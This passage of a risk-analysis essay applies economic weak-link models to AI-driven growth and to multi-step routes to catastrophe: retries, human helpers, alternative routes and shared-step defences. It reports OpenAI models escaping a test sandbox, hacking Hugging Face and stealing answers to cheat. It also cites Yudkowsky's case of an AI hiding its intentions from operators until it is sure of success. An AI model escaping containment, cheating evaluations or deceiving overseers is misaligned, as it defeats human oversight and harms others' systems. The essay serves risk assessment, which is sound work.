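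Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ (phi), which measures the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas and back. They give an approximation for it:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is again the yearly improvement in people, x is the automation rate and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. Private business's automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2.

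The more exact value of Φ for private business is 0.95, so the slow simulation is only just on the steady side of the threshold. Its growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. The formula again uses the ChatGPT estimate of the automation rate. Halving that rate alone would reduce Φ to about 0.6 and long-run growth to between 1% and 2%. The later years of these simulations therefore deserve little weight. The slow start is more credible, because the loop needs time to build up whichever side of the threshold Φ is on.

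### What the critics reject

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth, because nothing in the model is specific to AI and decades of data may be a poor guide to a technology that has changed so much in the last few years. Coey was responding to the January version, in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040. The March version emphasizes the computer-industry simulation, which the January abstract and introduction did not mention. This partly answers the objection, although the simulation is still based on past automation, in this case computers between 1987 and 2017.

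Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Real companies have strong incentives to work on their bottlenecks. Baumol's logic supports this, since a task that takes up 83% of costs is a very attractive one to automate. But companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. The objection is strong only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than before, or if the incentive becomes much stronger as fewer human tasks remain.

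Jones and Tonetti assume that each new idea makes the next one harder to find, and they take the strength of this effect from earlier research. Coey thinks AI could weaken the effect by helping scientists find and combine existing work. The slow simulation is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that a small change would eventually produce it. Raising φ, the parameter for how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, from −2 to −1 would lift Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4. The paper's rough formula would still put the explosion more than a century away. Coey adds that the model lumps all ideas together, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research.

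Adding "digital workers" to the model, as Coey suggests, would change less than it might seem, because capital can already replace labour completely within a task. Jones and Tonetti also show that a new way of doing a task has the same effect as an improvement in the existing machines or workers. The new element would be a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, perhaps much faster than ordinary capital. Coey also questions the assumption that each task is done either by a machine or by a person, since many people now do tasks jointly with AI. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at the work that only they can do, it strengthens the weak link directly. The model can't represent this effect, because better computers in it never make people better at purely human tasks.

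A simpler objection appeared on the blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, after a talk by Jones. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because robots should match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

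This disagreement is mostly about the model's assumptions. If machines could do every task within a few years, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would explode too, and the blogger expects the model to produce matching forecasts given the right assumptions. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Robots have improved quickly since then, but no language model got any laundry into the washing machine in Artificial Analysis's simulated tests, so it is still bold to forecast that machines will do general physical work by 2030.

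The blogger goes too far, though, in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The same post predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030. If robots do the work but electricity is scarce, electricity is the weak link, and how much the shortage limits growth depends on how easily something else can replace electricity.

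## What the models predict when the product is harm

Kremer's function and the weak-link models describe firms that are trying to make something valuable. Applying them to a catastrophe means giving each economic quantity a counterpart on a harmful route:

| In the economists' models | On a harmful route |
|---|---|
| The firm | An attacker, or an AI system acting on its own |
| A task | A step |
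| A worker's q | The chance that the step succeeds |
| The value of a perfect product | The harm if every step succeeds |
| Expected output | Expected harm per attempt |
| A task's share of cost | The step's share of the attacker's time and money |

The arithmetic stays the same, but it now depends on five assumptions that suit a car factory better than an attack:

- The route follows a fixed recipe, and every step in it is necessary.
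- Nothing can replace the lagging step.
- The attacker gets only one attempt.
- An attempt that fails partway does no harm.
- The attacker has to build something that works, not break something that already does.

An attacker violates one of these assumptions by hiring a chemist, trying again after a failure, or wrecking a dam instead of making a weapon. The assumptions that the recipe is fixed and that failed attempts are harmless are also open to doubt.

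### Is there a fixed recipe?

In probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, safety engineers trace sequences of events that could end in an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely each sequence is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the method to AI but think the usual version is inadequate, because an AI system can cause harm through a sequence that nobody listed. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask assessors for broad probability ranges, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures.

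Even a correct calculation for one recipe gives just a minimum for the danger from AI, because an overlooked route can only add to the total risk.

Some analysts multiply scores for general traits of an AI system instead of the steps of a recipe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against multiplying traits such as capability, autonomy and access to outside systems, because any zero makes the whole score zero. They want that zero justified for each specific pathway. For example, an AI system with no direct access to the outside world can still affect it if a person acts on its advice, and a single action can do lasting damage even if someone switches the system off immediately afterwards.

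As an illustration, they offer a smooth S-shaped curve in which no single low trait forces the score to zero. They haven't calibrated it, and it can't represent an impossible step without a separate restriction. Multiplication is still the better choice for a recipe whose steps are all necessary.

### Plans that fail late

Suppose a group plans to use AI to seize a country permanently. The plan has five steps, and the last is to keep control once the army and other countries fight back. As in the earlier five-step route, the first four steps each succeed 95% of the time and the last succeeds 10% of the time. The group takes over permanently in only 8% of attempts, but it reaches the fighting in 81% of them, and people die in that fighting even if the coup fails.

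If the fighting alone does a fifth as much harm as a permanent takeover, the average harm per attempt is 23% of the full amount, almost three times the success rate. The order of the steps now matters too. If the 10% step came first (recruiting enough officers, say), nine attempts in ten would end before the fighting began, and the average harm would be just over 8%. A late failure is the most expensive kind for Kremer's firms because it wastes all the earlier work, and it is also the worst kind for the victims of an attack because much of the damage has already happened.

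Kremer's function can still handle this case if q keeps its original meaning, the expected share of the value that remains after a step. The last step of the coup then has a q of 0.28, because there is a 10% chance of the full harm and a 90% chance of a fifth of that harm. When the earlier steps are harmful in themselves, a lagging capability therefore protects people less than one would expect from its success rate.

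How much this matters depends on the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a civilisation-scale catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. They calculate the chance of reaching one of these through a catastrophe by multiplying the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that people then fail to preserve or restore what they need. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of such a failure give 0.5%. This calculation leaves out cases where people lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe.

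Gating is therefore a better argument against extinction than against mass death. Extinction would require killing people all over the world even as they adapt, but an attempt that failed at that point could still be the worst disaster in history.

### Low harm, hidden progress and a costly last step

If all five assumptions hold, the risk of harm stays low while one step lags. If that step has a 10% chance of success, the whole route has at most a 10% chance. Companies accept a 10% chance that a new product will flop, but a 10% chance of a pandemic would be appalling, so a lagging step protects against the worst outcomes only if its success rate is close to zero.

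Progress on the other steps is hard to detect from outcomes. Suppose the lagging step succeeds 1% of the time, and AI developers raise the success rate of each of the other four from 50% to 95%. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises thirteenfold, from 0.06% to 0.8%, but the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail only falls from 99% to 85%. Because all the attempts would most likely fail in both cases, the absence of AI catastrophes so far is only weak evidence of how many steps AI systems can already do. Tests of the individual steps would reveal the change much sooner.

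The weak-link models also predict that the steps AI doesn't speed up will take a growing share of a group's time and money. If each of the five steps takes 20 days and AI makes the first four 100 times faster, the whole attempt takes about 21 days instead of 100, and the last step's share of the time rises from 20% to 96%. Baumol's cost disease is the same effect in an economy. The prediction gives investigators some idea of where to look, since a group that spends nearly all its time and money on laboratory work will leave most of its traces there.

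But the group can spend its 79 spare days on the lagging step, just as the car workers in the earlier example became musicians. If the extra time improves the odds of success at that step, progress on the other four makes the route more dangerous.

### The last arrival

A route to harm becomes available when the last capability it needs arrives. Suppose it needs five, and each is 80% likely to exist by some year. The chance that all five exist by then is 0.8⁵, or 33%, if they arrive independently, and 80% if a single advance produces them all.

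The difference is even greater early on. When each capability is only 20% likely, the chance of having all five is 0.03% if they are independent and 20% if they arrive together. A forecaster who multiplies the separate probabilities without asking whether the capabilities have a common cause could underestimate the danger several hundredfold.

Even if capabilities arrive independently, people can have very little warning. If each of five capabilities is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, each takes five years on average, but the last to arrive takes an average of 8.3. The fourth arrives, on average, 20 months before the last. During that gap, the route looks blocked even though AI systems can do four of the five steps.

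Real AI capabilities probably fall between independent and simultaneous arrival. Developers train one model for many tasks, so more computing power or a better training method tends to improve several abilities at once. But robot control needs data about movement, which mathematics doesn't. Giving the two cases equal weight would put the chance of having all five capabilities at 56% in the example where each has an 80% chance.

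The number of capabilities on the list also matters. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, mainly because AI could hugely accelerate science and technology. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says the series is weakest where it assumes full automation. If AI could do 99% of what scientific progress requires but could not run experiments or get regulatory clearance, the missing 1% might hold back the rest.

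Karnofsky replies that explosive growth might come from fully automating just a few activities, such as making better computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing. Similarly, a dangerous route could avoid most of the things AI is bad at. If a route requires three independent capabilities instead of five, and AI has an 80% chance of having each one, the chance of having them all rises from 33% to 51%. Karnofsky's list doesn't avoid much, however, since mining and manufacturing involve a lot of the physical work that is hardest for AI.

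### The missing gear

The "missing gear" argument is that AI could become far more powerful when one last piece is added, just as a clock missing one gear doesn't run until the gear is put in. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page, distinguishes this from the idea of a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough, because the last gear can be small. It quotes a remark that removing gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%.

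Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. They suggest that humans may have needed several abilities to be good enough before they could do things like reach the moon. AI systems might lag in long-term memory, for example, and then make an important jump "once the last piece clicks into place." They also compare AI to uranium. Adding a little more uranium can raise the average number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above one, and the reaction then keeps growing instead of dying out.

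The uranium example relies on feedback, which is not part of Kremer's function. In that function, expected harm rises in a straight line as the lagging step improves, so it jumps only if capability at that step jumps. If that capability takes five years to go from 10% to 50%, expected harm grows over the same five years. But progress on the other steps makes the line steeper, as in the earlier five-step route.

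*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviews several arguments for a sudden jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds none of them convincing. The group had verified only about five cases in any technology where one advance delivered more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. It accepts that steady improvement in boats could suddenly bring the next island within reach, but if people can see that a threshold is valuable, they should be willing to spend heavily to cross it early. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, with no great jump in value for money.

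This reply is weaker when the product is harm. AI Impacts expects jumps in measures that nobody is trying to improve. Few people are trying to make AI better at causing catastrophes, and malicious groups have tiny budgets compared with those of AI companies. A company trying to build a better laboratory assistant could unintentionally supply the last capability needed to cause harm.

### When people fill the gaps

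The other main reply is that people do whatever AI can't. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that AI's impact should therefore have few sharp thresholds. He thought culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected that before anyone built a very powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He also thought that by the time AI entirely replaced people in some process, they would be adding only modestly to the output of that process, so removing them would not suddenly release a bottleneck.

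In the five-step route, human help shrinks the jump in danger by bringing most of the danger forward. Suppose an AI system's success rate on the lagging step rises from 10% to 70%. Working alone, the system goes from completing 8% of attempts to completing 57%. If a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time had been doing that step, 49% of attempts would already have been succeeding, so the same advance adds only eight percentage points. An economy benefits from getting its output sooner, but when the output is harm, the lagging step gives less protection to anyone who was counting on it.

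Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected companies to build industries that combine people with one thing AI does well, with little effect on GDP until AI could bypass the human economy altogether. In comments on Christiano's essay, he rejected the idea that a system with 19 of the 20 key insights must have nearly the same impact as one with all 20. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions had launched a year before Bitcoin.

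He also described an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it, whereas an AI that was certain of hiding everything would act. So harm could appear suddenly even if the ability to hide improved smoothly. Human attackers who expect only one chance have the same reason to wait.

Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually improve and greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Coding has roughly followed that course, but robots' sudden improvement on precision tasks in late 2026 looks more like the jumps Yudkowsky expected. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the dispute, suggests that people's views come more from how they do mathematics than from observations, so such examples may not change many minds.

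Christiano's case for smooth progress was also about usefulness, which developers work hard to improve. He noted that features nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Almost nobody who builds AI is optimising it for harm.

The danger is more likely to grow gradually if the missing capability improves slowly and people are able and willing to supply it in the meantime. A trained biologist in a terrorist group might do so. The danger is more likely to jump if one advance brings the capability close to full strength, if the attacker waits until success is nearly certain, or if people can't help. AI Impacts illustrates the last case with driving. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human driver's steering. An AI system acting against people's wishes would also risk exposure by asking them for help.

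Even a danger that grows gradually could leave little time to prepare. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and about an 80% chance that it takes less than ten.

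### Reverse salients

All these forecasts depend on how long the lagging capability stays behind, which developers can partly control. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, used the term "reverse salient" for a part that falls behind the rest of an advancing system. He said in a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, that he took the image from a lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun, where a bulge in the French line was so dangerous that the French concentrated on correcting it. In Edison's lighting system, the reverse salient was the filament, which didn't last long enough. Hughes thought "bottleneck" was too rigid and simple a word for a front whose parts advance and fall back unevenly.

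Reverse salients, the lagging parts that hold back a system, attract effort. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), many inventors worked separately on the problems holding back electric power, such as those with generators, transformers and light bulbs, and often solved them at the same time. If AI follows this pattern, one company's decision not to work on a lagging capability won't delay it for long.

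Moving researchers to the unsolved problem can shorten the delay. Suppose 100 researchers divide equally among five problems, four of which need 100 researcher-years each and the fifth 200. If everyone stays put, the four are solved after five years and the fifth after ten. If the other 80 researchers move to the fifth problem after five years, it takes one more year instead of five. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that researchers can change fields without any loss of time or productivity and that five times as many people work five times as fast.

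Inventors may also get around a reverse salient instead of fixing it. TU Delft's *TDSI L3 Systems Approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, says inventors must first restate it as a problem they can solve, and that other systems may emerge if they fail. Edison's direct current could reach only the centres of towns. Engineers could seek better ways to transmit it or build small, cheap power stations, but in the end alternating current solved the problem. A lagging step on a harmful route could likewise stop mattering, without getting any easier, if someone finds another route.

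Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the "jagged frontier" experiment, applied Hughes's idea to AI in *The Shape of AI*, a 2025 essay on One Useful Thing. He argued that AI companies concentrate on whatever holds their systems back, citing how quickly the systems improved at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. His main example is making slides. Language models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Presentations improved suddenly when Google's image model Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw a whole slide as a picture. Mollick expects more sudden improvements like this, with little warning.

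The example illustrates the missing gear well, but image models had been improving for years before they were good enough for slides. Anyone who tracked image quality, and not just presentation quality, would have had plenty of warning.

Mollick also gives examples of lags that more effort may not remove. AI had made very little progress on remembering what it learns from new tasks, even though many companies were working on it. Clinical trials still need patients, who take time to recruit and monitor. Hughes found that local governments in Victorian England held back large electricity networks for many years to protect their independence. A lag can last if the problem is hard enough or if people with power want to keep it.

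How long a weak capability will keep limiting a harmful route depends partly on whether it also limits products that companies want to sell. Weakness in skilled laboratory work and long-term memory clearly does, so the fact that these capabilities have lagged so far is not enough reason to expect them to keep lagging. Lacking a skill useful only for making weapons limits no ordinary product, and companies have good reasons to keep their models from learning it.

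## Other people, tools and routes that can replace a missing ability

Even if AI companies keep a dangerous skill out of their models, an attacker may be able to get it from a person, a piece of software or another AI system. Jones and Tonetti's model allows this substitution, since either a machine or a worker can do each task. A missing capability therefore blocks a route only if the attacker can't find anyone or anything else to do that step.

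Suppose the AI system in the five-step route works with a biologist, who is better at the weak step (laboratory work, say) and worse at everything else:

| Who does the work | Success at each of the four strong steps | Success at the weak step | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Biologist alone | 50% | 60% | 4% |
| Each does what it is better at | 95% | 60% | 49% |

Neither is much of a threat alone, but together they complete the route about half the time, four times the sum of their separate success rates. The profile that matters is therefore the team's, which is the best that any of its people, AI systems or tools can do at each step. Even a helper who succeeds at the weak step only 20% of the time doubles the AI system's chance of completing the route, to 16%.

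Help also has drawbacks. Teams don't automatically give each task to whoever does it best, as when GPT-4 made the consultants worse at the task beyond its abilities. A helper may also go to the police. If the attacker cares only about success, recruiting the biologist is worthwhile unless the chance of betrayal exceeds 83%, the point at which the chance of success falls from 49% back to 8%. Most criminals also want to stay out of prison, so they would accept much less risk. For some steps, few people may have the right skill, and almost none of them would want to help with a massacre.

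### O-ring automation

In the table, an AI partner does not improve the biologist's laboratory work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason to expect improvement. It adds a limit on the worker's time to Kremer's function.

In their model, a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best to spend the same time on every task, which gives an output of

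(a × h/n)ⁿ

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ (theta). If machines take over k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n − k that remain, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When automation takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can use the freed time to do the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. For example, Gans suggests in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a lawyer who no longer has to review documents can take more care over strategy.

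Output can therefore rise even if the machine does its tasks worse than the worker did. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from aleximas's economics newsletter, describes the machine as "slightly" worse, but the formula allows a much bigger gap. In a job with five tasks, handing one to a machine leaves 25% more time for each of the other four. That alone multiplies output by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, so the machine needs to be only 41% as good as the worker was for output to stay the same. If machines take over four of the five tasks, they need to be 67% as good.

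These thresholds are so low because quality in the model rises in proportion to time spent. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a strategy is unlikely to produce one five times as good.

*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some evidence that automating one task leads people to put more effort into the rest. In its field experiment, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job and a redesigned one. Cashiers who scanned goods faster took longer to collect payments. But trying harder probably helps more with scanning groceries than with carrying out a difficult experiment.

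### Why automation can come in bundles

Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. Suppose the worker with five tasks produces 1 unit of output and that machines do each task as well as the worker did. One machine raises output to 2.4 and two raise it to 4.6. If each machine costs 1.7 units to rent, renting one loses money because it adds only 1.4 units, but renting two adds 3.6 units and costs 3.4. As the rent gradually falls, the firm goes straight from no machines to two. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms can also make such jumps when the machines' quality improves smoothly.

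Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give another reason for bundles. In their model, production is a sequence of steps, and AI can do several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Leaving a step to AI can make sense even when a person has the comparative advantage in it. The person would have to take over the work mid-chain and then hand it back, and these handoffs may outweigh the benefit of their extra skill.

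Handovers also lower the chance of success on a harmful route. If each one fails 10% of the time, the team's 49% chance drops to 44% when the biologist's step comes last, which takes one handover, and to 40% when it comes in the middle, which takes two. An improvement in AI that removes a handover could therefore raise the danger even if AI is slightly worse than the biologist at that step.

Firms also have an unusually strong reason to automate the last human task in a job. aleximas points out that a firm that automates one of 20 tasks still has to employ someone for the other 19, but a firm that automates the only remaining task saves the whole wage. Once AI can do the last human step in an attack, the attacker also no longer needs anyone who might refuse to do it or tell the police.

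### AI that does only the easy steps

An attacker who saves time on the easy steps can spend it on the hard one, like the group with 79 spare days in the earlier example. Gans and Goldfarb's model of jobs suggests how much this could raise the danger, but they don't write about attacks, so this application is an inference.

Suppose an attacker works alone for 100 days and spends 20 on each of five steps. The attacker succeeds 80% of the time at each of four easy steps and 10% of the time at the hard one, so the whole route succeeds about 4% of the time. An AI system then takes over the easy steps. It is no better at them than the attacker and can't do the hard step, but the attacker can now spend all 100 days on that step. If the chance of success at the hard step rises in proportion to the time spent, it reaches 50%, and the whole route succeeds about 20% of the time.

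The danger has risen fivefold even though AI's lagging capability hasn't improved. Even an AI system that succeeded at each easy step only 60% of the time would raise the chance of completing the whole route from 4% to 6%.

The size of this effect in practice depends on whether extra time helps with the hard step. If spending five times as long only doubles the chance of success, the route succeeds 8% of the time. If the obstacle is a material that the attacker can't get, more time may not help at all, and the success rate stays at 4%. A test of whether AI can do the hard step would miss this effect. It would be more informative to give people the time that AI would save them and measure how much better they do.

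The kind of step AI takes over also affects who becomes more dangerous. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. If software takes over the routine part of bookkeeping, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their wages rise. But more people can do a job if a machine takes over its most difficult part.

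AI that does the hard step of an attack lets people who can do only the easy steps carry it out, whereas AI that does the easy steps mostly helps people who can already do the hard one. Suppose 1,000 people in a country can do the hard step and a million can do the easy ones. If one person in 100,000 would attempt the attack, the smaller group most likely contains no attackers, while the larger one contains about ten. Help with the hard step is therefore more worrying when the obstacle is expertise, but help with the easy steps matters more when a few capable people are already trying and are short of time.

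### What evaluators have said about outside help

People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities have long known that a missing ability can come from elsewhere. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out an early plan for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, but noted that the user, crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) or other AI systems could sometimes supply one of them. One of their examples was a model that could assemble a biological weapon "with human assistance".

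One list of nine dangerous capabilities includes two that could help an AI system obtain others. A persuasive model might talk people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't, and a model that could earn money might pay them to. A system that can do either could recruit someone to do laboratory work, so its own weakness at that work is much less reassuring.

Shevlane and colleagues also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. This rule works only if evaluators also consider what the user can do. Otherwise, the AI system in the table would look fairly safe with an 8% chance of success, although any competent biologist could raise that to 49%.

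By late 2024, some AI companies were defining danger partly by the user's expertise. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes their policies at the time. Google's included a threshold for a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. OpenAI's covered models that helped an expert create a new kind of threat, as well as models that helped anyone with basic training in the field.

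Karnofsky noted that the tests in those policies, such as answering questions about weapons, were much easier than actually making a weapon. He suggested a harder test, in which an AI model guides an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. This would measure what the amateur and the model can do together, so a model could do well without being able to handle a test tube. But the result would apply only to amateurs, because a trained chemist might succeed with the same model where an amateur failed.

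In 2026, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the same point by comparing an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Each attacker starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when used by a novice and by a government with a weapons programme. The guide recommends that evaluators specify which attacker they have in mind and record which human steps and physical obstacles remain. Such a record would show what help the attacker still needs, which is more useful than a score for the model alone.

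The list can go out of date even if the model never changes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the risk can change when a company connects a model to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. They also warn that testing parts separately can miss what they do together.

### Choosing the best route

Kremer's function describes one recipe, but an attacker can compare several and pick the best. For each route, the attacker puts the best available person, AI system or tool on every step and multiplies the success rates. The chance of success in one attempt is then the highest of these products:

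Chance of success = the largest value, over all routes, of q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose the five-step route, with an 8% chance of success, is one of three. Another has three steps at 60% each, which gives a 22% chance overall, and the last has seven steps at 90% each, which gives 48%. The attacker should choose the longest route because it avoids the step that AI is bad at. Someone who studied only the five-step route would underestimate the danger by a factor of six.

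More routes make this problem worse. If ten routes have chances of success scattered at random between 0 and 10%, the average is about 5%, but the best is typically about 9%. An attacker who judges the routes poorly will do worse than the rule implies. However, someone who can switch routes when a step is blocked may do better than someone who has to choose in advance.

AI systems can find routes that people didn't plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Stealing answers was a way to get a good score without solving the problems as intended.

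But having many routes doesn't help if they all share a difficult step. If every route includes a step that works 10% of the time, no route can succeed more than 10% of the time, however many there are and however well the attacker chooses among them. That 10% has to be the best rate anyone on the team can achieve, not just the AI system's own.

Shared steps are therefore good places for defences. In the example with three routes, blocking the best one still leaves the attacker with a 22% chance of success. Halving the chance of success at a shared step halves it for every route. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or other fissile material, which CSIS points out AI can't supply. For biological weapons, CSIS recommends protecting the point where digital instructions become physical material, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. The US government's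 update to its screening rules was due in August 2025, but CSIS found it still unfinished a year later.

A step that every route seems to require may still be avoidable. Every route to building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, but a group that steals a finished weapon doesn't have to obtain the material separately. Shevlane and colleagues covered this case by counting access to existing weapons, as well as help with building new ones, as a dangerous capability. The reliability of the 10% limit therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for routes that avoid the shared step.

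### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of people they had deceived and an AI tool that belonged to the company. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that handled the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the hackers knew his role and who his colleagues were.

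In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him for a position at a company that didn't exist. The coding test they asked him to download contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. They carried out the theft nine days later. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies responsibility.

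Most of the steps in the Binance hack were familiar hacking techniques. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that only the use of Binance's own tool required an AI model. Segal thinks the hack was new because the victim, not the attacker, had the AI.

The hackers got what they lacked from Binance itself. Its engineers unknowingly gave them access, so a helper doesn't have to be willing or even know that an attack is under way. Testing the AI models that the hackers could have bought or downloaded would have revealed nothing about the tool inside the company. When Binance shut them out in June, they got back in through a different employee.

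How much the AI tool mattered is less clear. It may have let the hackers reach the two wallet developers when they otherwise couldn't, or it may only have saved them time. People did most of the work in either case, so the theft is better evidence that attackers combine whatever help they can find than that AI has made such attacks possible.

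## Repeated attempts as a replacement for reliability

The Binance hackers lost their first way in before they succeeded. Persistence like this can make up for low reliability. Kremer's two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, but they would do quite well if their kitchen could cook each dish ten times at almost no cost, taste them all and serve only the best.

AI systems can often work like that kitchen. Anyone who can run a model can run it again from the same starting point, or run a thousand copies at once, and discard the failures. An attacker may need only one success, and so could tolerate failing nine times in ten, a rate that would bankrupt a car factory. Kremer's assumption still holds for software if failures are expensive, recur for the same reason, can't be told apart from successes, or expose the attacker.

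### The arithmetic of retries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The AI system completes the five-step route 8.1% of the time, so it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at the whole route.

An attacker who repeats only the failed step does better. With up to ten tries at each step, the four strong steps are almost certain to work and the weak one works 65% of the time, so the whole route works 65% of the time. Ten tries at the weak step have the same effect as raising the AI system's success rate per try on that step from 10% to 65%.

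Progress on the strong steps can also leave time for more retries. In the earlier example, AI cut a full attempt from 100 days to 21, which lets the attacker make 17 attempts in a year instead of three. The chance of at least one success rises from 22% to 76%, even though the system is no more reliable at any step.

Retries don't help if a system lacks an ability entirely, but a short test can't distinguish a missing ability from one that rarely works. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing 20 tests in a row. An attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts with that system is almost certain to succeed at least once.

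### Copies that fail alike

Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they tend to fail at the same things. Suppose the 10% success rate at the weak step is an average of 20% against half of the targets and zero against the rest. Ten tries at a randomly chosen target then have a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if the tries were independent. If the system always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others, ten tries at the same target are no better than one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that, in general, shared variation of this kind lowers the chance of at least one success.

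Real agents' attempts at the same task are often strongly correlated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts per task would have solved almost all of them.

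*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes METR's repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For 83% of the pairs of a model and a task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. Part of the gap is because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length.

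The agreement between runs could also come from a temporary fault, such as a server problem, that affected all the runs METR started in the same batch. Zhao found no sign that runs from the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches, though the test would usually miss a modest effect. If the task itself causes the agreement, trying again later with the same model won't help much, and the attacker would need a different model, method or target.

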